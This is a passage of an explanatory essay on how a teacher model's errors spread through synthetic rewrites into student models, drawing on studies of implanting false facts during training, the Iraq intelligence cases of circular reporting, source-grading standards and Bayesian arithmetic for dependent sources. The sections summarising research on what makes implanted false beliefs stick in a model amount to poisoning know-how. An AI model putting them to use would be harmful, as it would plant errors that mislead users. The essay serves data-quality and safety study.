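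The student is less likely to learn an error if its repetitions are spread far apart in training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which researchers injected fictional facts during pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, but the gain decayed unless another exposure reinforced it. Forty rewrites of an error scattered through trillions of tokens would therefore raise its final probability less than forty near the end of training, or forty in a small finetuning set.

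So a developer can't use the threshold of 2,000 documents as a safety margin. A student trained on 40 rewrites of an otherwise unknown fact might or might not give the wrong year when asked for it.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

A student may confirm the wrong year before it can produce it. Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they asked their eight models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. Some of the proposals were wrong, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing. In all four model families, the models learned to judge an answer before they learned to give it. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell when either ability appeared.

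When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce what they had learned, but their ability to recognize it declined slowly and then leveled off. A student that reads the reservoir texts early in training could therefore stop giving 1931 when asked for the completion date and still answer "yes" to "Was it completed in 1931?"

Commercial models show the same difference. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When the researchers supplied a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

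Training on corrected text may not fully remove an error, for a related reason. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. The models began to give the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked about each answer, they confirmed both. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was wrong. A developer who discovers the mistake about the reservoir and adds 40 corrected texts might therefore get a student that answers "1934" but still confirms 1931 when asked about it. Adding text that says 1931 is wrong might help, but the researchers did not test this.

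The researchers looked for the same effect in commercial models using the weekly Billboard chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence, since a song from a neighboring week is a harder wrong answer anyway. The main experiments are also limited because they added facts by finetuning on short, explicit sentences, whereas a rewritten page may mention the year once in passing.

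### Variety of wording and format

The variety that helps a student learn what is on a page also helps it learn errors, though how much it helps depends on the kind of question.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all 40,000 were paraphrases of one description. More varied prompts hardly affected how the model answered direct questions, but greatly improved its use of the false fact in related reasoning. Documents such as articles and reports also implanted belief better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens.

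*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave answers that were only approximately right, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than lenient marking. They had particular trouble with questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another. Training on varied examples worked better, even when the examples only restated the fact or asked for it, without showing how to apply it.

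In the reservoir example, 40 copies of one sentence might teach the student to say "1931" when asked for the year. An FAQ, a tutorial and a summary make it more likely that the student will also use 1931 to work out the dam's age or to decide which of two reservoirs is older. Those wrong answers wouldn't contain the year, so the error would be harder to find.

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, paraphrase helped only models with at least seven billion parameters and slightly harmed those with one billion. The benefit also depended on batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each parameter update. With 256 texts per batch, verbatim repetition did nearly as well as paraphrase, and with 1,024, paraphrase had no consistent advantage. Variety may therefore matter less in large-batch training than the smaller experiments suggest.

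### What the student already finds plausible

A developer can estimate the plausibility of an added claim before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false options. This probability predicted how well finetuning would implant each fact, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from one to ten predicted much less. These figures are rough because they cover only 24 facts, but the method takes little compute, and the results suggest measuring the student's probabilities rather than asking it for ratings.

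A good teacher tends to add plausible errors. If it generates a wrong opening year for the reservoir, the year will fit the region, the type of dam and the engineer, and these same clues make the year plausible to the student.

The problem may be worse when the student is a later version of the teacher. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* compares models' answers before and after they read a proposed answer in a prompt. Across twelve models, a wrong answer was more persuasive if the model had already given it some probability, and models adopted their own typical errors more readily than errors typical of other sources. In the paper's example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127. If the model was already inclined to answer 137, the report reinforces a mistake it might have made anyway.

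That study concerns prompts, so applying it to training is an inference. But a student that shares most of its training with the teacher probably starts with a similar bias towards 1931. The 40 rewrites would then strengthen that bias, and fewer exposures might be enough. An unrelated student could start with a bias towards a different answer and need more exposures.

### Errors that agree with one another

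The 40 rewrites agree on 1931 because they share one enriched version of the page. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of agreement. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, stated it vaguely, and contained obvious signs of automatic writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Removing the contradictions and stating the false fact more directly both strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

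A teacher can also make the same kind of error about different subjects. For example, it might give the year construction began as the year of completion for every reservoir it writes about. The student might then learn this habit as well as the individual wrong dates. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied a similar case in mathematics by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced the error in every problem of the same type.

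Measuring a preference for the correct answer is harder than it looks. Suppose the training text gives 17 × 4 = 68 once and a wrong answer once, and that the program making the errors could have written any of ten wrong answers. A model that has learned only that half of all answers are wrong might give 68 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. In a comparison with any one wrong answer, 68 wins by ten to one, even though the model has no preference for correct answers as a group. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the possible wrong answers:

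share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong*ᵢ*)).

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, as expected for a model that just reproduces the frequencies in its training text.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters modestly favored the correct answer, whose share was 59.0%. Comparing the correct answer with only the wrong answer that appeared in training would have given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference on the random-error corpus. With one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model did not favor the correct answer, whose share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov considered only answers of equal length.

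The paper's first version explained this by compression. Learning to predict text is mathematically similar to learning to compress it, and a model has to memorize random errors one by one, whereas one correct method covers every problem. A false rule is just as compact, so the model should learn it just as well. Krestnikov withdrew this explanation after his own controls failed to support it. When he increased the number of false rules from one to two in one experiment, the model's success in comparisons with a single error rose from 47% to 79%, but the new measure stayed at about 48%. The model had only divided its probability among more wrong answers. Making a single false rule more complicated produced a similarly misleading result.

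A later experiment points to predictability instead. Krestnikov used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and varied how the training text selected each wrong answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the selection was random and 43.4% when the model could predict it from one digit of the problem. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer that the rule selected. The lower share might reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a pull towards the false rule.

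Frequency also mattered. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors were less damaging. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct answer still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

The models did prefer the truth to one consistent false rule of a different design. These results also come from small models and almost entirely from mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. He did test Wikipedia text in which each name was always replaced with the same substitute, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the original.

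This suggests that in a rewriting pipeline, a single teacher's systematic errors are more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones, though nobody has tested this with a teacher's natural errors. If so, a student might partly resist wrong dates that vary unpredictably, but not a consistent error like dating every reservoir from the start of construction. The student is also at a greater disadvantage with the reservoirs than with Krestnikov's problems, because the correct year may not appear in the training text at all.

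Using several teachers could make some of the errors less consistent, but fewer than one might hope. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on past stock market prices, where both were more than 90% accurate. The two models made mistakes on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance, even though different companies built them.

### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

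A rewrite may attribute the year to the water company, to a local historian or to nobody. Such attributions have an effect when models read conflicting claims in a prompt. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repetition could overturn this preference. Showing the same social media claim twice moved the models towards it by an average of 30 points, nearly as much as the 34 points when the two copies came from different users. Naming both users above a single copy moved them by only 6 points. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from the number of people making the claim.

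Metales and colleagues found that models differ in this. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when three identical reports carried one outlet's name, but 71% when they carried three different names. Attributing the three copies to famous outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News) instead of the other outlets did not raise acceptance in any of the four models, and made it much lower in two.

Named sources seem to matter even less in training. Slocum and colleagues revised their documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. None of these changes affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

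However, there is evidence that models can learn during training which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. They then finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz" means Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings used as tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did.

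The model then trained on new definitions, all correct, with no questions about them. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned from its earlier training how much to absorb from each kind of text. The effect grew as the tag became more reliable, and it was stronger in larger models.

The difference was small, however, and the data were artificial. The difference became noticeable only at about a billion parameters and shrank as batch size grew. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain.

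Jia and Wu's later study, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), found a much stronger response to a reliable signal, though in a different task. Jia and Wu finetuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions where a high reward score always marked the correct option. When they moved the score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time on a test of common sense. The models followed the mark more closely when it had been more reliable in training. Nonsense words also worked as marks. The models could see the mark while answering, so the experiment didn't test whether they would absorb more from marked text, but it does show that finetuning readily teaches a model to use a signal that has worked before.

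These findings are compatible because the institutions in the synthetic documents had no record of being right or wrong during finetuning, whereas the tags and reward scores did. A feature of the text seems to matter only if it has helped the model predict other text, and an impressive name may not have.

This could make matters worse for rewritten text. A teacher's style is recognizable, and most of what the teacher writes is true. If students learn to trust features that accompany accurate text, a student might learn to trust the teacher's style, and would then be more likely to learn an added error written in that style. This is speculation, but it follows from the same evidence that might otherwise seem reassuring.

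### Whether students discount a common origin

The experiments with tags show that a model can learn to absorb less from an unreliable source. Reliability is different from independence, though, and the experiments don't show that a model can learn to absorb less from the fortieth text because it has the same root source as the other 39.

This is the least tested link between the teacher's error and the student's confident answer. The synthetic documents come close to a test, since all 40,000 for each fact came from one description. The models still believed most of the plausible facts, so any discount for the shared origin was too small to protect them. Belief remained strong even though Slocum and colleagues had put the same marker at the start of every generated document. But they had no comparison models trained on equally many documents with independent origins, so we can't tell whether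 the models applied a small discount or none.

Models can account for shared sources in a prompt, at least when they are told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four commercial models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. They also tested an instruction to count each source only once. When reports from the same source were identical, the instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct probability, which suggests that it had been counting copies as extra evidence. When the reports' errors were independent, the instruction made the answers of Haiku, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate. For Opus and Sol, accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as it would for a model that had been right without the instruction.

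Models can also learn to resist repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice in the prompt. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition. However, the model was explicitly trained towards the answer it would have given without the repeat.

A student that trains on rewrites has neither advantage. It isn't told how the texts are related, and ordinary next-token training never shows it what it should have concluded from a single copy. Discounting related texts is also unlikely to help it predict text, because rewrites of one page mostly agree, so treating each as good evidence for the next will usually improve its predictions.

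No one has yet compared matched students that read a claim equally often, where one student's copies all trace back to a single source and the other's to many. Until someone does, a developer should plan as though the student does not discount repetitions that share a source.

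## Tracing reports to their origin, as intelligence analysts do

A student model probably can't tell that 40 texts share one source, so someone has to trace the texts to their origin before training. Intelligence analysts have faced a similar task for decades, because they read reports from agents, defectors and allied services and often don't know who first supplied the information. Official inquiries into the intelligence about Iraq before the 2003 war show in unusual detail how analysts can mistake one source for several.

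### Two ways that one source can look like several

Circular reporting arises in two ways. In the first, several reporters rely on the same source. For example, an informant sells the same story to three intelligence services, each service passes it to a fourth, and the analysts there see three reports that agree. In the second, a report returns to its author through someone else, and the author mistakes it for confirmation.

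Something similar happened to the writer Alex Haley. While researching the book that became *Roots*, he told a group of Gambian experts his family's story about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte. They looked for an oral historian who could confirm it and found a man in Juffure, who told Haley a very similar story. The man later turned out to be retelling what Haley had told the experts.

Rewriting can produce both patterns. The 40 texts that give 1931 as the reservoir's completion year all repeat one source, the teacher. If the developer then asked another model to check the year, and that model had trained on some of the rewrites, it would repeat the teacher's error and appear to confirm it.

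### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile laboratories. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, traced the belief almost entirely to one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball.

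Curveball had applied for asylum in Germany. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) explains that the German foreign intelligence service interviewed him and shared its reports with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed them to the CIA. He spoke in English and Arabic, and translators put his words into German and then back into English. Only one American met him before the war, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent.

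The DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Official wording became more certain over time. In December 2000, analysts attributed the claim to "a single source" and wrote that they couldn't confirm it. In October 2001, the CIA judged in a report that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. By September 2002, CIA director George Tenet was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The evidence still came mainly from Curveball, but a senator who heard only Tenet's statement couldn't have known that. A rewrite hides the teacher's uncertainty about 1931 in the same way.

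Three other sources seemed to confirm the story, each with a single report:

- An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons. He took this back in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled or corrected his report.
- A source connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator. It didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, and by July analysts were using the report again.
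- Another source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission's public report calls this source problematic too, without explaining why.

The agencies' joint estimate nevertheless attributed its claim about the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account, but one of those sources was the man the DIA had identified as a fabricator nine months earlier.

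This was mainly a failure to check one bad source. There is no public evidence that the other three got their stories from Curveball, and investigators found no connection between him and the Iraqi National Congress. The WMD Commission put most of the blame on analysts' strong prior belief that Iraq had such weapons, which made them too ready to accept his story. The DIA also saw its role as only passing on his reports, and it left analysts to decide whether he was credible, though they could judge only whether his story was plausible and not whether he had been where he claimed.

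Sources who have never met may still not be independent. UN inspectors had reported in January 1999 that Iraq once considered mobile production, so two people who wanted to please Western officials could have invented similar stories from the same public information. It is not known whether that happened here. Similarly, two teacher models trained on the same web pages could learn the same mistake.

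Circular reporting did make Curveball's support look broader than it was. A CIA memorandum in December 2002 noted that several allied services had also judged him credible, but they were all judging the same man. British analysts had also received his story through an ally. A second informant then told them about mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making animal feed. He was suspicious of its purpose but didn't connect it with biological weapons. The British government's public dossier of September 2002 nonetheless presented his report as intelligence that "confirms" the mobile facilities.

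The WMD Commission also observed that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirming evidence, even when they all came from one source.

After the invasion, US forces found two trailers. When officials showed Curveball photographs of them, he picked out components like those he had described. A CIA assessment in May 2003 presented the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons program. But analysts suspected the trailers because of his account, so his recognition of them added little evidence. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

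Some of the supposed confirmation of Curveball's reports did not support his claims about weapons. At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an analyst defended him because his reports were detailed and other information supported them. An operations officer replied that this information showed only that he had been to a particular place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A developer can make the same mistake by checking that a rewrite gives the dam's correct height and then trusting the completion year too.

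### The forged Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger is a clearer case of circular reporting. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on the alleged deal, one of which included what it called the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons of uranium. According to the Washington Examiner's *The White House, the CIA, and the Wilsons*, a CIA bulletin in October 2001 noted that no other source corroborated the deal. In February 2002, a more detailed report seemed to support parts of the earlier accounts, and a CIA official attributed it to "a very credible source".

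In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of forged documents about the same deal. *Case Study* reports that the CIA eventually traced all three intelligence reports to these forgeries. Someone who had counted the reports and the documents as four separate pieces of evidence would have been relying on a single source.

A press account quoted by the blog emptywheel describes how this may have happened. A former CIA official said the man offering the documents was an occasional informant for American, British, French and Italian intelligence. The man had taken them to a CIA station chief, who recognized them as fakes and threw him out. But the CIA circulated a similar report from Italy because it didn't know the Italians were relying on the same man. This is one former official's memory of events, though it fits the recall of the three reports.

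The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* (2005) describes repeated French warnings to the CIA in 2001 and 2002 that nothing supported the allegation. Because the French had investigated the allegation themselves, one of their warnings should have counted for more than another report based on the forgeries.

The forgeries also gained credibility because Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican really had visited Niger in February 1999, and the CIA had earlier reporting about plans for the trip. That reporting was consistent with the supposed agreement but didn't confirm it. Iraq later explained that the ambassador had gone to deliver an invitation to Niger's president.

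The CIA both counted reports without knowing their common origin and failed to examine that origin when it had the chance. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received the documents in early 2003, it recognized them as forgeries at once. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA could have noticed this months earlier without knowing how many services had repeated the claim. Tracing the reports would still have helped, by showing that they all depended on one set of documents. The CIA withdrew its three reports only in April 2003, after the war had begun.

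The uranium claim mattered less to the agencies' joint estimate than its later fame suggests. Most agencies took Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes as evidence that it had restarted its nuclear program, wrongly thinking the tubes were for enriching uranium. Only the Department of Energy, which doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, relied on the uranium reports.

Britain maintained that its judgment rested on other intelligence. The British government had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium from Africa, not that it bought any. Its foreign intelligence service, SIS, had two sources on Niger that it considered independent, one of which relied on documents. Britain also had intercepted communications about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger, and separate intelligence about an approach to the Democratic Republic of Congo. After the IAEA exposed the forgeries, SIS investigated the source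 with documents but stood by the other. British inquiries in 2003 and 2004 accepted Britain's position, partly because the government had not seen the forged papers when it made its assessment. In June 2003, the CIA reviewed its remaining evidence and no longer found it sufficient to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

Britain hadn't seen the papers, but this is weak evidence that its intelligence was independent of them, because the CIA hadn't seen them either when it received three reports based on them. SIS's second source and the intelligence about Congo are stronger evidence, but the source's identity remains secret, so outsiders can't check whether that source was independent.

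### Grading the source and the information

Analysts rate a source's reputation separately from the evidence for a particular claim. Under the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, each report receives a letter for its source and a number for its information. NATO's current standard uses the same approach.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
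|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth can't be judged |

The two grades can differ considerably, since good sources make mistakes and poor ones are sometimes right. Confirmed information from a moderately doubtful source gets C1, according to the article *Intelligence source and information reliability*. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* describes the common grade B2 as information that comes from a source with a strong record and is consistent with other reporting, but that nobody has independently confirmed.

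Suppose a developer graded the year 1931 this way. If the teacher is usually right, it might get a B. The year is plausible and fits the rest of the page, so the developer might give the information a 2. A careless checker who found the year in 39 more rewrites would raise the 2 to a 1, but the grade shouldn't change, because those rewrites aren't independent sources. Even a 2 might be too generous, because the only evidence for the year is that the teacher wrote it.

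*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that such systems hide analysts' subjective judgments instead of guiding them. Terms like "usually reliable" are imprecise, so two analysts can give the same source different letters. Irwin and Mandel also suggest that B2 appeals to analysts because it makes a report seem valuable without making them seem overconfident. They would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidelines that account for context. That would suit language models too, since a teacher may deserve an A on famous bridges but a D on obscure reservoirs.

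They also make a criticism that is more important for circular reporting, which is that the grades don't record whether a source is primary, with direct knowledge of the matter, or secondary, passing on what someone else said. Two allied services could both deserve a B for their past work and still be repeating the same informant's story, and an analyst who saw only the grades couldn't tell.

### What US directives require

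After the failures over Iraq, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, issued common rules for analysts. The current versions of the two main directives, ICD 203 and ICD 206, date from 2015.

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors include what access a source had, whether anyone has validated it, and any motive or bias. Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Rewritten training text usually lacks this distinction.

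ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets detailed rules for citations. Analysts must add a numbered reference whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The reference should point to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. Analysts must also describe in the reference anything that affects the source's quality, unless they have already done so in the main text.

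ODNI also "strongly encourages" analysts to summarize all their sources together. The summary should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, which sources matter most, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". A good summary of the evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories would have shown that about 100 reports came from one man whom US intelligence had never questioned about them. But the summary isn't required, and ICD 206 has no test for when corroboration is meaningful.

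A newer standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial information. ODNI issued the current version in December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Commercial databases often combine and resell information from elsewhere. A citation to one should therefore include who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and how it was enriched or changed, according to Pangea Research. A similar citation for a page rewritten by a teacher model would name the original web page and describe how the teacher changed it.

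The standard also requires analysts to document their use of AI. A model's output can depend on its version, settings and prompt, so readers need this information to judge the output. An example citation from the software company Babel Street names an AI platform and quotes the whole prompt, a request for a report on Beijing. Readers could see from it how the text was made, but they couldn't trace any particular fact in the text. A developer who recorded only the teacher's name and prompt for each of the 40 rewrites would have the same problem, because the record would not distinguish the year from the facts on the page.

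Agencies often prepare several versions of one report for readers with different security clearances. ODNI's technical specification *Multi Audience Collections* notes that someone who finds several versions in a search may be unable to tell how they are related, which can lead to circular reporting. The specification lets an agency package the versions together. A developer could similarly link every rewrite of the reservoir page to the original page and to the enriched version that introduced the year.

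Such links would also help with corrections. When the DIA identified its fabricator, analysts had to remember the notice and recognize his report, though the text didn't always make clear that it was his. The WMD Commission found that in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to track which finished reports or briefings had used which sources. ODNI has since issued standards for revising and recalling intelligence products. A developer who corrects the web page but can't find its 40 rewrites has the same difficulty the agencies had.

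### Before counting a second report

Under the directives, analysts must judge for themselves whether two reports are independent, but the Iraq cases suggest they should ask the questions below, which are easy to adapt to rewritten text.

| Before counting a second report | Before counting a second rewrite | For the year 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Who first made the claim? | Does the source page contain it, or did the teacher add it? | The teacher added it. |
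| Do both reports lead back to the same source? | Do the rewrites share a page, an enriched version or a teacher? | They share all three. |
| If the sources are separate, could the same thing have misled both? | Could another teacher have learned the same mistake from the web? | Yes, so a second teacher's agreement would be limited evidence. |
| Was the source in a position to know? | Did the teacher have a document that gives the fact? | The page doesn't give the year. |
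| Does the second report confirm the disputed claim, or only details around it? | Does the evidence support the added fact, or only the rest of the text? | The page supports the height, not the year. |
| Has anyone withdrawn the original report? | Has the developer found every text that repeats the claim? | Correcting one rewrite leaves 39. |

Tracing a model's claims differs from intelligence work in a few ways. Analysts can, at least in principle, question a source. When the CIA finally gained access to Curveball in March 2004, its officers asked him about satellite images of the site where he said mobile laboratories came and went. The images showed a wall about six feet high across the route. He couldn't explain it, and in May the CIA recalled his reports. A developer can ask a teacher model where it got the year 1931, but its answer may also be plausible but false.

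However, a developer can run the teacher on the same page a hundred times and see whether the year changes. CIA officers could not have tested Curveball this way, because he would have remembered telling his story before.

Motives are also less useful as a warning sign with teacher models than with human sources. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to gain permanent asylum, and officers had noticed that he became less helpful once he could stay in Germany. A teacher model can fill in a missing year without any motive to deceive, so a developer has to look instead for subjects and formats where errors are more likely.

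The student is in a worse position than either the analyst or the developer. Analysts know that a report may be a copy, though they sometimes forget to check, and they can set it aside while they find out. During training, the student has only the text and whatever labels the developer left in it. It can't call the water company, ask for the original page, or delay learning the year until someone has checked it.

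## Calculating what agreement among rewrites is worth

A developer who has traced the 40 texts to one teacher knows that they aren't 40 independent sources. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much confidence the texts justify, even in harder cases, such as when two teachers tend to make the same mistakes. The calculations below assume we don't know that the reservoir was actually completed in 1934.

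### From one report to forty

Suppose the completion year is one of 20, all equally likely at first. A source gives the right year with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the year it gives is a random one of the 19 wrong years, so each wrong year has probability 0.4/19, or about 0.021.

A newspaper gives the year as 1931. Bayes' rule weights each possible year by its initial probability and by the probability that the newspaper would print 1931 if that year were right. The probability of 1931 is then its share of the total:

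(1/20 × 0.6) / (1/20 × 0.6 + 19/20 × 0.4/19) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.60.

The calculation is easier to extend to more reports if we use odds. Before the newspaper's report, the odds on 1931 are 1 to 19. The newspaper is 0.6/0.021 = 28.5 times as likely to print 1931 if that year is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by this factor, the likelihood ratio, gives 28.5/19 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is again a probability of 0.60.

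Suppose an encyclopedia also gives 1931, and its editor worked independently, from other records. The likelihood ratio is again 28.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 × 28.5 = 42.75 to 1, a probability of 42.75/43.75 = 0.977. A third independent source would raise the probability above 0.999. Agreement raises the probability so much because two mistaken sources would pick the same wrong year only once in 19 times.

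With rewrites, once the teacher's enriched version contains 1931, the next text will contain it too, whether the year is right or wrong. The probability of seeing 1931 in that text is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 another 39 times leaves the probability at 0.60.

These results assume that the 20 years start out equally likely, that we know how reliable the sources are, and that a mistaken source is equally likely to pick any wrong year. The starting probabilities matter a lot. If 1931 had started at 0.5, the newspaper alone would have raised it to 0.966. But the assumption about wrong years is the most likely to fail with language models, because they give some wrong answers much more often than others.

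### When a source may have copied

Often we don't know whether the encyclopedia's editor checked the records or copied the newspaper. Let *c* be the probability of copying. Given that the newspaper printed 1931, the likelihood ratio for the encyclopedia is

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.6) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.021).

If *c* is 0.9, this is 0.96/0.902 = 1.064. The odds rise only from 1.5 to 1.596, and the probability from 0.60 to about 0.615.

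| Probability that the encyclopedia copied | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5 | 0.977 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.890 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.702 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 |

Even a 10% chance of copying makes the agreement much weaker evidence that 1931 is correct. If 1931 is wrong, the editor is unlikely to have arrived at it independently, so copying is the main explanation for the agreement.

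With 40 reports, the result depends on how the copying happens. Suppose 39 writers each decide separately, with probability 0.9, to copy the newspaper. About four will have checked the year themselves, and if all 40 reports still agree, the probability that 1931 is correct rises to 0.944. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that one press agency gave all 39 writers the newspaper's year, and a 10% chance that they all worked independently. Then 40 matching reports leave the probability at 0.60. Forty independent sources with this reliability would almost never agree completely, so complete agreement among the reports mainly shows that the agency supplied the year. A pipeline that makes every rewrite from one enriched version works like the press agency.

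### The effective number of sources

A simple formula summarizes dependence among many sources. Suppose *n* sources estimate something and their errors all have variance σ² (the average squared error, if they are right on average). If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance is

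(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources whose average would be equally precise:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Forty reports with an error correlation of 0.9 count as 40/(1 + 39 × 0.9) = 40/36.1, or about 1.1 independent sources. Adding more reports hardly helps, since the effective number of sources can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.11.

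The formula assumes that all sources have errors of the same size and uses one correlation for every pair, so it can hide a cluster of near copies. It also measures the precision of an average, not the probability that a particular answer is right. For example, the 39 writers who decide separately whether to copy have an average error correlation of about 0.81, which makes the 40 reports equivalent to 1.2 independent sources. Yet their complete agreement justifies a probability of 0.944 that the answer is right, far higher than 1.2 sources would justify. The effective number is useful for deciding whether to pay for another source, but a developer needs the likelihood ratio to judge a specific claim.

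### Transmitting and generating knowledge

Tucker makes a related distinction in *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence analysts should use testimony. A source that passes information on can only transmit knowledge, and the recipient can't end up with more reliable information than the source had. If someone with a reliability of 0.9 repeats information from someone with a reliability of 0.5, the result has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

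However, several independent sources together can generate knowledge more reliable than any one of them. In Tucker's example, an analyst wants a seven-digit number that a source can't remember. When asked to guess, the source says the first number that comes to mind, which is worth almost nothing. Then another source, asked separately, guesses the same number. The chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million, so the number is almost certainly more than a random guess, even though neither source believed it.

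The analyst still has to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as both sources having thought of a well-known taxi company's number. Similarly, two teachers asked when the reservoir was completed could both give the year construction began.

Agreement is most informative when a chance match is unlikely. Tucker points out that with a yes-or-no question, it takes seven independent sources to bring the probability that they all give a particular answer by chance below 1%. Sources are less likely to match by chance on a year, though agreement on "the 1930s" would be much weaker confirmation than agreement on "1931".

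A faithful paraphrase only transmits the claims in its source. If 90% of the claims on a web page are correct, a teacher that preserves them perfectly produces text in which 90% are correct, even after 40 paraphrases. The teacher can do better only by drawing on other evidence, for example by comparing the page with a construction log. Its memory of a fact can also serve as other evidence, unless it learned the fact from the same page.

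Tucker defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. This definition is not quite enough for language models, since two teachers that never trained on each other's text can still make the same mistake.

### The same mistake in networks of sensors

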